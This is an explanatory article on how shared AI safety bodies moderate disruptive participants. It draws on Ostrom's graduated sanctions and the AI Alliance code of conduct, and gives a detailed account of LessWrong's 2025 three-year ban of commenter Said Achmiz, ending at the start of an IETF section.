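# How shared AI safety forums, working groups and consortia handle disruptive participants

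## Shared safety bodies, and what counts as disruption

AI developers, academic researchers and governments settle many AI safety questions in shared bodies, where people from rival or unrelated organisations argue over evidence, draft tests and agree on what developers should disclose. No single employer can discipline all of them, so the group depends on its own rules when one participant makes the work impossible or others accuse a participant of trying to. These rules may be a detailed written procedure or little more than the chair's judgement.

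Moderation means any action by the people in charge that limits what participants say, where they say it, or who may say it. "Sanction" is a narrower term that means a penalty for breaking a rule or norm. A chair who closes a heated discussion for the evening is moderating it without sanctioning anyone.

### Who may enter, and who can exclude

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how groups manage shared resources, put boundaries first in her list of the features of long-lived institutions. Ostrom (2008) argued in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* that rules about who can enter and who can exclude others affect how much trust and cooperation participants expect from one another. Bodies that deal with AI safety differ a good deal on both points.

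An open forum, such as LessWrong, lets in anyone who registers. Many AI alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, and its moderators can exclude participants. In one case they escalated from a rate limit to a three-year ban. In online communities, founders and the people they appoint usually hold this power. On the small social-media servers that Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, administrators control whether registration is open, closed or by application.

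Standards groups write technical specifications, and their entry rules vary. The Internet Engineering Task Force accepts anyone who joins a mailing list. Joint Technical Committee 21 writes standards to support the EU's AI Act for the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send its experts, so a chair who wants to remove one generally has to go through the body that sent them. When a government convenes a drafting group, it issues the invitations and can withdraw them. The European Commission issued the invitations for the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the Act.

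A consortium is a group of organisations that join under a membership agreement. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. When a consortium expels a company, the company's staff also lose their seats.

Exclusion is therefore much more serious in some bodies than in others. A commenter banned from a forum can publish elsewhere the same day, but a delegate who loses a seat on a standards committee no longer has a say over rules that their employer may later have to follow.

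### Incivility, obstruction, hidden aims and dissent

Complaints about a difficult participant tend to conflate several things. Incivility means insults, mockery or personal attacks, and a reader can usually spot it in a single message. Obstruction, which takes longer to spot, means reopening settled points, demanding another vote, or sending so many comments that nobody can finish a draft. A participant may also have a hidden commercial or political aim, as when an employer tells its delegate to delay a standard until a product has shipped. Persistent dissent is open disagreement that continues after most of the group has made up its mind.

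Disruptive participation is conduct that stops a group from doing its work, whatever the person's intention. Bad faith is taking part with a hidden aim, such as delay, that conflicts with the group's stated purpose. Either can occur without the other. Well-meaning people can do damage by dragging conversations off-topic, as TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) note in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of moderation on Wikipedia. A courteous delegate with secret instructions may never disrupt a meeting. Dissent on its own is neither disruption nor bad faith, though colleagues who are tired of it may report it as either. TeBlunthuis et al. mention that disgruntled users sometimes coordinate complaints to target opposing viewpoints.

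In a hypothetical case, a working group is writing a standard for testing whether an AI model can help an attacker break into computer networks. One member, who works for a developer, objects to every draft. She objects politely and on technical grounds, first that the test set is too small, then that the graders disagree too often, then that the pass mark is arbitrary. Each objection delays the group by a month. She may be a dissenter who thinks the test measures the wrong thing and that no draft has fixed it. Colleagues who remember voting on the pass mark in March will call her behaviour obstruction. If her employer has a model due in the autumn that would fail the test, she may be serving a hidden aim, though she could still believe her objections. By the sixth draft, someone will also think her emails are contemptuous.

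A chair can ask an objecting member which draft she would accept and whether her employer has a stake in the outcome. If she can name an acceptable version, and drops an objection once the group has met it, dissent is a more likely explanation than deliberate disruption. Her motive is still uncertain, which is a good reason to write rules about conduct, such as how often a member may reopen a decided point, and to leave intention aside unless there is documentary evidence of it.

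Whether a forum recognises disruption also depends on what its organisers examine. The Knight Foundation's *Examining the Role of Punishment in Social Media Governance* criticises platforms for assessing individual pieces of content while overlooking who was involved and how they behaved before and afterwards. A forum that judged each message separately would notice a rude remark but miss a participant who had politely obstructed its work for six months.

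The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, has a code of conduct that gives examples of unacceptable behaviour: sexualised language, trolling and personal attacks, harassment, and publishing private information. The examples do not include obstruction or hidden aims, so a steward who wanted to act on them would have to stretch a final clause about conduct "inappropriate in a professional setting".

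Part of the explanation may be that the Alliance borrowed its text. It adapted the code of the BigCode Project, which is based on the Contributor Covenant, a template common in open-source software. Kiene and colleagues conducted 40 interviews with leaders of online communities and found that communities adopt rules both to solve their own problems and to signal legitimacy to outsiders. A borrowed code is therefore weak evidence of what trouble a group has had or expects.

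### From a private word to expulsion

The measures below are listed roughly from mildest to most severe. The order is not fixed, since a public rebuke can hurt a senior researcher more than a week-long rate limit.

| Measure | What it costs the group | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Private word or written correction | A chair's time; other members may think nobody acted | Some embarrassment |
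| Cooling-off period, a pause to let tempers settle | Delay, sometimes for everyone | Little, if the pause covers all sides |
| Public warning | A likely argument about the warning itself | Loss of face before colleagues |
| Moving or removing a contribution | Staff time, a gap in the record, complaints of censorship | Lost work and a smaller audience |
| Rate limit, a cap on how often a person may post in a given period | Slower replies, including useful ones | Having to choose which critics to answer |
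| No-contact order or exclusion from one topic | Someone has to police it | Loss of part of the work |
| Suspension, for a fixed time or until the person meets a condition | Missing expertise, then an awkward return | Absence while others take decisions |
| Ban or expulsion, indefinite or lasting years | Permanent loss of a contributor, and perhaps a rival group | Loss of standing, contacts and influence |

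Appointing a neutral facilitator, meaning a chair, mediator or moderator with no stake in the outcome, differs from the measures on this list because it penalises nobody. The group does have to pay for the facilitator and give up some control over its own agenda.

The AI Alliance uses a shorter enforcement process with four steps. Stewards begin with a private written warning that explains the violation, and may request a public apology. The second step is a warning with a period of no interaction with the people involved, including on social media. The third is a temporary ban for serious violations, including sustained inappropriate behaviour. The fourth is a permanent ban for a pattern of violations, for harassment of an individual or for aggression toward classes of people.

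*Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, Reagle's course notes on managing online communities, lists the claim that a ban limits continuing damage only if the banned person cannot easily return under another account or does not realise that the ban exists. Bodies made up of organisations face a similar problem, because a company can replace an excluded delegate with a colleague who has the same instructions. The notes also list the claim that redirecting a post creates less resistance than deleting it.

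### Why start small

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and grow with repeated or more serious violations. Ostrom found them while comparing shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed. They puzzled her because she had spent 15 years studying policing, where the economics of crime suggested that a penalty *F*, imposed with probability *p*, deters a violation worth *g* to the violator only if *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. If monitors catch one violator in ten, the fine has to exceed ten times the gain, but in many of the self-organised systems the first fine was too low to make any difference to this calculation.

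For example, a 1621 rule from the Dutch common of Exel fined villagers who kept too many sheep 6 stuivers for each extra animal at the first offence and double at the second, and left the penalty for a third offence open. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the rule.

Ostrom explains the first penalty mainly as a way of giving members information. Most members of such groups are conditional cooperators, who keep the rules as long as they believe others do. If a violation passes without comment, those who notice it start to feel like fools, and cooperation can break down. From a token fine, the violator learns that somebody was watching, and everyone else learns that the rule still holds. A small fine also allows for error and hardship, because it shows the violator that the others still trust them and want only a small acknowledgement. A heavy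 first penalty would end that trust, possibly over a mistake.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded published cases for each of Ostrom's principles. They found graduated sanctions in 13 of 17 successful cases and 7 of 19 failures, a moderate correlation with success of about 0.4. The correlation was 0.79 for having monitors who belong to the community or answer to it. Three Indian forest communities in the review all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest successfully. Some critics whom the review cites doubt that groups with strong social ties need sanctions at all; in one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus.

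Historical records offer less support for the principle of graduated sanctions. De Moor and colleagues examined the rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England and found hardly any graduated sanctions. The ratio was 0.07 for the Dutch commons, 0.01 for the Spanish and zero for the English. Commoners who governed themselves also attached fewer sanctions of any kind to their rules. The findings show that a group can survive for centuries without a formal scale of sanctions. But the researchers cannot rule out that informal warnings helped, because they chose commons that had lasted and could recover only formal penalties from the archives.

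However, a laboratory study of people sharing a resource found that graduated penalties were more effective than strict ones in the long term, according to a summary by collective-action.info, a website on institutions for collective action. The study is Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*.

Sara Kiesler and colleagues applied the idea to online communities, where participants can use up a forum's attention and goodwill, in a 2012 chapter, "Regulating Behavior in Online Communities". Its central claim about graduated sanctions is that they make sanctions more legitimate and therefore more effective. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) quotes this claim. Someone who has already been warned and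 then briefly suspended has less reason to call a ban arbitrary, and so do their friends. *OC Kraut Design Claims*, a set of study notes on the chapter, also records the argument that graduated sanctions, explicit rules and formal roles for enforcers make it more likely that anyone will impose a sanction at all. This seems plausible for a volunteer chair, who may be reluctant to expel a colleague but willing to send a note.

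Wikipedia's sanctions escalate from posted warnings to a ban, according to a study quoted in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022).

The theory fits people who did not know the norm or slipped, but it fits people acting in bad faith poorly. The Integrity Institute, in *escalating penalties*, a guide to the practice on online platforms, warns that highly motivated actors often understand the leniency well enough to exploit it, doing harm while staying below the threshold for severe penalties. A delegate with instructions to delay would presumably treat two warnings as two chances to delay without penalty.

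### Reasons, fairness and appeal

In *Punishment and Its Discontents*, a study of permanent bans in an online game, Kou (2021) observes that moderation often mimics a legal process, in which someone flags conduct, someone judges it and a penalty follows. Kiesler and colleagues argued that groups should also adopt legal safeguards. Consistent criteria, a chance to argue one's case and a route of appeal should make decisions more legitimate, as should moderators who are impartial members of the community with limited or rotating power. People comply more readily with decisions they regard as legitimate. Their chapter also recommends face-saving ways to correct a violation, which suits professional groups where reputations are at stake.

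Part of the case is that moderators make mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues regard arbitrary and unfair sanctions as inevitable in any system, and report that newcomers who feel unfairly treated lose motivation, particularly when nobody explains the decision. They describe one remedy from the technology news site Slashdot, which let ordinary users rate moderators' decisions and withheld moderating privileges from anyone whose judgements others disputed.

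*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) cites earlier studies that found benefits in explaining decisions to the people sanctioned, and examines whether explanations also benefit bystanders. In a safety body, the bystanders may matter most. If a chair suspends a critic without giving a reason, the other members have to guess whether the offence was the critic's tone or opinion, and cautious members will keep their own opinions to themselves.

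Experiments suggest that it also matters who makes the rules. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom describes laboratory games in which players could pay to fine one another. They fined so often that the cost cancelled out the gains. Most fines fell on players who overused the shared resource, but a few looked like revenge against players who had added little to the overuse. Groups that could talk first and chose to adopt their own sanctioning system earned 90 percent of the best possible return. Students sharing tokens are very different from engineers drafting a standard, but a member of a standards group could also use a complaint to take revenge.

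The AI Alliance code is thin when measured against these arguments. It provides for a prompt and fair investigation, and for giving reasons for moderation decisions "when appropriate", but not for an appeal.

### Two ways to be wrong

A group can err by excluding a useful critic or by keeping someone who drives others away. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Reagle quotes in *Online Moderation*, describes communities as walking a tightrope between "the chaos of too much freedom and the sterility of too much control". With the same evidence, a chair who tries harder to avoid one error risks more of the other. Better evidence reduces both risks. Graduated sanctions, besides being fair, help provide it, because each small step shows whether the person will adjust before the group does anything it cannot easily undo. The drawback is that other participants have to put up with the conduct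 in the meantime.

Wrongly excluding someone is also easier to notice than wrongly keeping them. An excluded critic can complain in public and often has supporters. People who leave because of a colleague usually just stop attending, and the chair may assume they are too busy. In the invented working group, suspending the member might let a flawed test go out with nobody left to object. If she stays, the two junior engineers who wrote the first draft may have left by the seventh draft.

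## LessWrong: from rate limit to a three-year ban

For eight years, LessWrong's moderators could not decide whether they would lose more by excluding a critic named Said Achmiz or by keeping him. They warned him, suspended him while they negotiated terms, limited how often he could comment, and in August 2025 banned him for three years. The case is unusually well documented because the four longest arguments about his conduct run to about 190,000 words, but some of the evidence comes from private conversations that outsiders cannot check.

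### How LessWrong works

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason well. His essays on the subject, known as the Sequences, are its founding texts. He was also one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many early readers came to share this worry, and the site became one of the main places where alignment researchers argue in public. It declined in the mid-2010s, and a team led by Oliver Habryka then rebuilt it as LessWrong 2.0.

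Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. Only approved members can post there, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where ordinary users can comment. Someone banned from LessWrong can therefore no longer comment on those posts there.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and users with a higher running score, called karma, have stronger votes. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, his announcement of the ban, Habryka (2025) explained that moderators do not look at who cast which vote unless they suspect abuse. Moderators also screen new users, rate-limit some whose contributions are poor, and show rejected posts on a public moderation page.

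Since 2018, authors with 50 karma have also been able to bar someone from commenting on their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 can do the same on their posts that reach the front page. These thresholds matter a good deal to Zack M. Davis (2026), whose 18,000-word *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* is the longest rebuttal of the ban. Davis is a long-standing LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, and he is openly contemptuous of the moderators.

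In his 2009 LessWrong essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", Yudkowsky argued for firm moderation on the grounds that good online communities usually die because they refuse to defend themselves. A few people arrive who lower the standard of conversation, the people who came for the conversation drift away, and members who regard any exclusion as censorship prevent the moderators from acting. Achmiz accepted the principle, according to the moderator Raymond Arnold, but disagreed about what was lowering the standard.

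### Early warnings

Achmiz joined LessWrong in 2010. He helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, and a separate website that hosts the Sequences. He was known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, sometimes in a one-word comment, and for saying so when the answer did not satisfy him.

The moderator Elizabeth van Nostrand gave him his first warning in about 2017. He had written that a discussion technique was less credible for having come from the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to the site. In private messages she told him to change his manner or face a ban. He answered that commenting wasn't worth the care over tone she wanted, and that he would rather not take part. The team then insisted that he be as tactful in public as he had been in those messages. According to Habryka, he neither changed nor left, and nobody banned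 him.

The next warning followed a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman on how to explain things. Hoffman had complained that schools teach skills unconnected with students' lives and unlike those in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz set the two passages side by side and added only "Hm." He later explained that he thought fantasy was a poor guide to practical teaching. After the thread grew to 32,000 words, the moderator Ben Pace officially warned Achmiz that he would be suspended for one month if he again drew an author into a long exchange by demanding a lot of explanation and offering little in return.

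The moderators' accounts differ on whether this worked. Arnold recalled in 2023 that Achmiz had mostly stopped the behaviour for a couple of years. Habryka wrote in 2025 that nothing had changed and that the team had lacked the energy to pursue it again. Arnold also recalled that Achmiz refused to change his general style but offered to stop commenting in certain ways if the moderators gave him specific rules. Pace's warning was partly such a rule, though a moderator still had to judge how much work each side had done.

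### Suspended until they came to terms

Duncan Sabien, a popular author on the site, thought the moderators were far too passive. He wanted them to correct misrepresentations of what people had said within about a day. Early in 2023 he published a set of discussion norms, which the moderators considered drawing on for site policy. He then published "Killing Socrates", an attack on a style of questioning that he thought destroyed collaborative work. The post did not name Achmiz, but readers recognised him. Sabien had already barred some critics from commenting on his posts, and Achmiz could not reply there.

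Arnold spent about 40 hours in one week on the dispute that followed. His post about it drew 560 comments. He wrote that Achmiz and Sabien were probably among the five users who attracted the most complaints, and possibly the top two, and that both had qualities he would be sorry to lose. Each could post two more comments about his verdict. Beyond that they were suspended until they had agreed terms with the team, and Habryka reprinted the three options they were offered:

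- They could commit themselves, credibly, to a significant change in behaviour.
- They could accept a technical limit on their participation that did not depend on their good conduct.
- They could lose the right to comment on other people's posts but still write their own.

The second option followed from Arnold's view that both men obeyed concrete instructions, but each was working hard towards a version of LessWrong that the moderators did not want. Ordinary rules are meant for people who have occasional lapses, and they do little about someone who follows every rule while working towards a different goal.

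He had reasons not to simply ban Achmiz. Most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable, his technical work had helped keep the site's older writing alive, and it was useful to have someone who resisted fashionable ideas. He wanted Sabien to promise not to delete all his posts again, and to accept that moderators would not drop everything to referee his disputes.

Suspending the two men until they negotiated terms had some advantages over a fixed suspension. Neither would return after a month to exactly the same argument, and either could shorten his absence by agreeing to something. But the moderators decided what counted as a credible commitment, so they were negotiating with people they could keep out indefinitely. Sabien said he expected to be content with most versions of the options. Davis condemned the restrictions on Achmiz.

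Achmiz received an individual rate limit of three comments per post per week for three months. This fitted Arnold's complaint quite closely, since he thought the first couple of comments in a thread were usually worthwhile and the harm came when the exchange dragged on. Users objected that a cap doesn't prevent one-word comments like "Examples?", which people had also complained about, and that it cuts off the long exchanges in which two people sometimes work something out.

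The rate limit may have worked better than the ban announcement implies. In the announcement, Habryka wrote that Achmiz improved for a few months and then did the same things again. But Lukas Gloor, a contributor who had disliked Achmiz's questions in 2023, could recall no bad ones from the past year in May 2024. Habryka said in the comments on the announcement that this roughly matched his own impression, and that things had got worse in "the past few months". By that account, the improvement lasted well over a year after the limit ended.

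The moderators did not try a second, longer rate limit, and they never imposed the one-month suspension they had threatened in 2018. Their formal penalties were only loosely graduated, with a large jump from the rate limit to the three-year ban.

### The case for a three-year ban

In July 2025 an author barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz wrote about this on his own shortform, a page where users post brief notes, and Habryka reports that Achmiz and others there called the author a coward. A related argument over whether authors should have this power ran to 61,000 words. Habryka announced the three-year ban in August, writing that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to get Achmiz to become what Habryka considered a good commenter.

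Habryka began by granting much of what Achmiz's defenders say. Professional communities tend to slide into mutual praise, with members protecting one another's reputations and nobody calling a piece of work bad. Habryka called this the "LinkedIn attractor" and agreed that Achmiz helped LessWrong avoid it. He worried more about the opposite tendency, the "sneer attractor", in which people tear things down with vague contempt and build nothing.

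The main argument concerns a pattern that Habryka describes across many threads. Achmiz posts a question that could be read as curious or accusatory. The author writes a long answer. Achmiz calls it insufficient, the author tries again, and eventually someone asks what standard he is using to judge the work. Achmiz replies that he is only discussing its content. The author gives up and probably does not post again.

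Habryka thinks this is destructive because he guesses that a satisfactory reply takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. At that ratio, someone who spends an hour a day asking questions creates five hours of work for authors, who also look evasive if they stop replying. He compares it to a denial-of-service attack, in which easily sent requests overwhelm a server. Forum readers come and go, so few of them see the pattern, whereas people in a university seminar would notice a colleague who kept asking questions with easy answers and would tell him to interrupt less.

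The fivefold ratio is a guess, and Davis doubts that it matters, because checking a claim is usually easier than producing one, so the same complaint would apply to any reviewer. Readers can also vote down a question that wastes an author's time. In a long reply under the announcement, Achmiz focused on the words "easily answered" and argued that if his questions had been easy, authors would have answered them. He invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often somebody readily supplied a list. This is a good test, but neither his reply nor the announcement gives a count. Even a low number would be ambiguous, since authors may have had no examples or may have been tired of him.

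Habryka also suspected that voting misled authors. He thought that by the third reply in a thread, almost everyone still voting was either a moderator or one of a few users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. An author could then see their answers downvoted and conclude that the whole site disagreed. Habryka had not looked at the voting data and said he was not confident about this.

Habryka argues for severity using the deterrence formula from the economics of crime. Veiled aggression is harder to catch than open insult, so he thinks it needs a heavier penalty. One commenter answered that moderators are also most likely to convict the innocent of this sort of offence, and that a heavier penalty makes each such mistake worse. Habryka agreed that he had left this out of his formula. The omission is serious here because the alleged offence consists of implications that Achmiz denied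 making.

### Whether ignoring him was enough

An author who disliked Achmiz's questions could leave them unanswered, vote them down, or bar him from their posts. Habryka thought none of these was enough, and quoted a 2020 comment in which Achmiz said that an author who ignores a simple request for clarification should be interpreted as ignorant. The moderators had told users in a thread that they had no general duty to reply, but most authors would never read it. An author would see a critical question with a respectable score and feel obliged to respond.

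Davis shows that the quotation gives an incomplete picture. On the same day, Achmiz explained that the author need not reply personally, because someone else could answer or link to an answer. In 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any of his comments they thought unproductive. Habryka linked to the first clarification, but in a footnote. Still, authors who had read neither statement would have felt the pressure Habryka describes, whatever Achmiz meant by his questions.

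A stronger objection to the ban is that users could already bar Achmiz themselves. Eight had done so, which should have stopped his unwanted questions to them. Habryka answered that Achmiz discouraged people from using the tool by attacking those who did. Achmiz maintained that he had only argued for his views and had never called for anyone to be censured. Davis went through the comments that seemed to be at issue. He found a general argument that authors could use the tool to silence critics, a notice that Achmiz could no longer reply in a discussion, a comment Achmiz had written before discovering that he was barred, and replies to people who were talking about him.

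Those are ordinary things for a barred person to want to say, but they can also make an author hesitate to bar him, particularly if others join in and call the author a coward. The moderators could have forbidden him to discuss individual authors who had barred him but still let him criticise the tool. He stopped examining another user's record of bans when a moderator told him to, according to Davis.

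In July 2025, Davis suggested to the moderators that they publicise the tool before trying anything stronger. One commenter on his rebuttal had not known the tool existed. Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, thought authors might learn only after a bad exchange that they wanted to bar Achmiz. She proposed barring him from everyone's posts by default and letting individual authors readmit him, which would have protected newcomers while letting Davis keep a critic he valued.

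### Did he drive contributors away?

Habryka wrote in a footnote to the announcement that Achmiz was by far the most complained-about user, and that many top authors gave him as a top reason for not posting or commenting. This could have been the strongest evidence in the case, so a footnote was an odd place for it. Two months earlier, Habryka had guessed that more than half of the authors with over ten posts on which Achmiz had commented felt discouraged by him, and had named several.

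Achmiz replied that not one example had turned out to be straightforwardly true. Habryka disproved this by finding a comment in which Sabien told Achmiz that he had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. Davis then wrote to some of the people named and searched old threads for others. The table draws on Davis's findings and on the exchange between Achmiz and Habryka.

| Contributor | What is on public record | What it supports |
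|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off the site because he could not exclude Achmiz from the discussion | The claim, directly |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Said it would be good if Achmiz left | Strong dislike, from someone who had also moderated him |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Felt sneered at, and thanked the moderators for the ban | Dislike |
| DirectedEvolution | Named him as one of three people who made the site worse for them | Dislike, but did not favour sitewide bans for causing discomfort |
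| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023, then recalled no bad ones a year later | Dislike that faded; thought bans by authors a good solution |
| Benjamin Hoffman | Was upset by the 2018 thread, but said it was not a major reason for leaving | Annoyance |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion of Achmiz | Nothing; he does not remember the conversation Habryka cites |
| Jacob Falkovich | Wrote in 2018 that his negative impression had turned positive | The opposite, at least by then |

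Yudkowsky was also on Habryka's list, but Davis could not reach him. Habryka said he had listed Alexander because they had discussed Achmiz in about 2019. Alexander did not remember this but said he trusted Habryka. Habryka thought the relevant conversation with Falkovich might have come before the friendly comment.

The public record therefore shows that several established contributors disliked dealing with Achmiz and that one withheld work because of him. Habryka's larger claim depends on private complaints. In 2023 Arnold recalled seven complaints from non-moderators with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four said he was a central example of why they took part less. Arnold's recollection gives Habryka some support, but it comes from the same team, and nobody outside it can check who complained or what they said. Two of the names that Davis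 could check did not match Habryka's description, which is a reason to discount the rest somewhat, though it does not show that the complaints were invented.

"Top author" was also a loose category. When Achmiz pressed him, Habryka said he meant roughly the 50 or 100 active authors who he thought contributed most. He added that he would have banned Achmiz even without the complaints, based on what he had seen himself. Davis replies, persuasively, that if the comments were bad enough to threaten the site, prominent authors would be expected to have complained, so weak evidence of complaints should lower confidence that the comments were that bad.

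However, people tend to leave quietly, so public statements would be scarce even if Achmiz had driven them off. After the ban, one former reader said that fear of him had been perhaps an eighth of the reason for drifting away. In 2023 Sabien had proposed a better way to find out, which was for the moderators to ask roughly ten valued contributors who had left how they would have felt about moderation closer to what Sabien wanted. He predicted that most would have welcomed it, and promised to take their answers seriously if they said otherwise. He pointed out that the people still on the site were the ones who could tolerate it. A survey that included a question about Achmiz would have taken the moderators a small fraction of the time they spent arguing with him.

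Banning a critic can also drive away other contributors. One regular commenter said they were leaving in protest at the ban, and others asked them to stay because their criticism was useful without being unpleasant. Another user said that Achmiz had voiced objections that quieter people shared, and that his removal would make them more cautious. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, predicted that the site would get less criticism and that the remaining criticism would be no better. Habryka disagreed, saying that he wrote more criticism himself when he did not have to deal with threads like these.

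### Whether the ban broke the site's own principles

Davis thinks the announcement contradicts itself. Habryka agrees that authors do not own their reputations and that a forum need not accommodate people who are hurt by criticism, yet he bans a critic partly because authors come away dejected and feeling hated. Davis also thinks that a site that makes people get their arguments in order has to let commenters point out every error, including the ones an author considers minor, and that Habryka hardly discusses whether Achmiz's objections were correct.

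The record supports Achmiz on the Hoffman thread, at least. Habryka wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much intellectual work there after his opening comment. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments he had made on the substance, totalling almost 6,000 words, and Habryka had publicly called one of them great at the time. In private messages from that period, since made public, Habryka told Hoffman that he liked that comment and none of the others. Habryka therefore already had a low opinion of the thread at the time, but his later description of it was inaccurate.

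Davis also argues that the site's purpose changed. In 2017 Habryka quoted Salamon's argument that people working on these questions needed a single shared conversation, where others would answer their arguments and point out their errors. In 2025 he told anyone unhappy with his decision that there were many other places on the internet to go. Davis thinks a site that set out to reunite a scattered community has less right to exclude its long-standing members than a private club does. He argues that the existing tools for authors would have let people with different tastes share the site.

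Habryka said that he could cope with open disdain but objected to veiled disdain. Yet in July 2025, when Davis described the proposed restrictions as pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned in other threads. Davis concluded that hidden and open contempt were both forbidden, which left no permitted way to think badly of someone's work. This goes too far, because a forum can allow blunt judgements of an argument and still prohibit insults to the people who hold it. But Davis also reports that Habryka declined to say which forms of open aggression he would accept, and commenters need that information to follow the rules.

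Vaniver, who sits on Lightcone's board and has moderated the site, gave the ban weak support and offered the most considered defence of the values behind it. His model was the Royal Society, the scientific body founded in London in 1660. He argued that its members cared about social graces because they needed people to keep attending meetings and supplying observations, and that the enterprise involved both criticism and keeping everyone in it. Davis replied that the Society's motto was to take nobody's word for anything, and that a rationalist forum should train people to bear criticism instead of shielding them from it.

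Another commenter, who had read some of the early sources, suggested that the manners of the time helped people check each other's results, because a gentleman could report that an experiment had come out differently for him without seeming to accuse anyone of lying. If so, the useful question about Achmiz is whether authors corrected their work more often because of him. Davis says that Achmiz did prompt corrections, and describes cutting a favourite analogy from an essay after Achmiz kept objecting to it. Hoffman says he did not get much from Achmiz's comments. Neither side collected enough cases to settle the question.

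### One judge, or a vote

Habryka considered recruiting a panel of impartial judges but decided against it. Good judges would be expensive, he wrote, and people on committees tend to put in little effort because they have no personal stake in the result. He also thought institutions often use committees to make decisions harder to attack. He preferred to take responsibility himself, so that anyone who objected could talk to someone able to change the decision.

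He did adopt some court-like procedures. He would take at least a few days away from a heated discussion before banning an established contributor, encourage colleagues who disagreed to publish their reasons, and make past decisions easier to find. The person concerned should nearly always be able to defend themselves on the site. Achmiz could comment for two weeks in a thread under the announcement and send Habryka a statement of about 3,000 words to attach to the announcement.

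Users who disagreed could complain to the moderators, write a post, or leave, preferably loudly. They could also try to persuade Yudkowsky or the Lightcone board to have Habryka replaced. They had no other appeal. This falls well short of the safeguards that Kiesler and colleagues recommended, mainly because Habryka had been a party to the dispute for years. In one thread alone he had written about 40 comments disputing Achmiz's style. He may have known the case better than any outsider could, but he didn't have to convince anyone independent that he was right.

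Vaniver had suggested a vote modelled on ostracism in ancient Athens. Users would first vote on whether to hold an ostracism. If they agreed, each could write down a name, and anyone with enough votes against them would go into exile, which in Athens lasted ten years. The vote would show whether most users wanted Achmiz gone, which the moderators could only infer from complaints, and might reveal others whom users disliked but had never reported. It would also have democratic legitimacy, which the moderators' decision lacked.

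He saw serious drawbacks to a vote. Voters would know much less about the case than moderators, and a thousand people deliberating could easily use more hours than the moderators had. A moderator can talk to someone early and sometimes solve the problem, but a vote offers no chance of correction. Voting would also encourage factions. On a forum that values dissent, another problem is that an unpopular critic who is right would be an obvious candidate for exile.

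### After the ban

In September 2025 a user called Sting posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and made it a comment under his announcement. He said he had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement, expected new posts to take another hundred, and did not want the case reargued in a string of separate posts. He described merging threads as routine. Davis searched the site's data in May 2026, found 80 unlisted posts, and saw no comparable case of moderators hiding an established user's post over the author's objections. The question had a healthy score when Habryka unlisted it. It also concerned the claim that most needed outside checking, so hiding it made the moderators' account look weaker.

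The moderators allowed some of the argument to take place on LessWrong, where Davis published his rebuttal in 2026 and Vaniver answered it at length. Salamon wrote that her experience of Achmiz had been clearly positive and that she would have decided differently. She still supported the moderators' right to decide, saying that they had tried hard to find another solution and could not go on bearing the burden. In his search, Davis also found 11 posts that moderators had unlisted for breaking the site's policy on text written by language models. He does not object to this kind of screening.

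The announcement set some precedents for other users. Commenters are partly responsible for the implications that a substantial share of readers consistently find in their words. They should not try to win by outlasting everyone else, and asking many questions that moderators consider of little value may count against them. People who have built useful things for the community get more leeway, as Achmiz did.

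Achmiz had asked for explicit rules against particular kinds of comment, a better way for users to ignore one another, and separate areas with different standards of rigour. Habryka replied that the precedents were rules of that kind. The precedents are much harder to follow than a limit of three comments per post per week, because a commenter cannot know in advance how readers will take a question or whether a moderator will think it worthwhile. Achmiz was known for following clear instructions, even among the people who banned him. Habryka trusted him to stay away, so he did not turn on the software block for Achmiz's account.

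## The Internet Engineering Task Force: a written policy for disruptive participants

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the technical standards that computers follow to exchange data over the internet, including TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. LessWrong's moderators largely worked out their procedure while they argued with Achmiz. The IETF has had written rules for suspending people from its mailing lists since 2004, and in February 2026 it published a replacement, RFC 9945. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and its own procedures.)

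### Open lists and rough consensus

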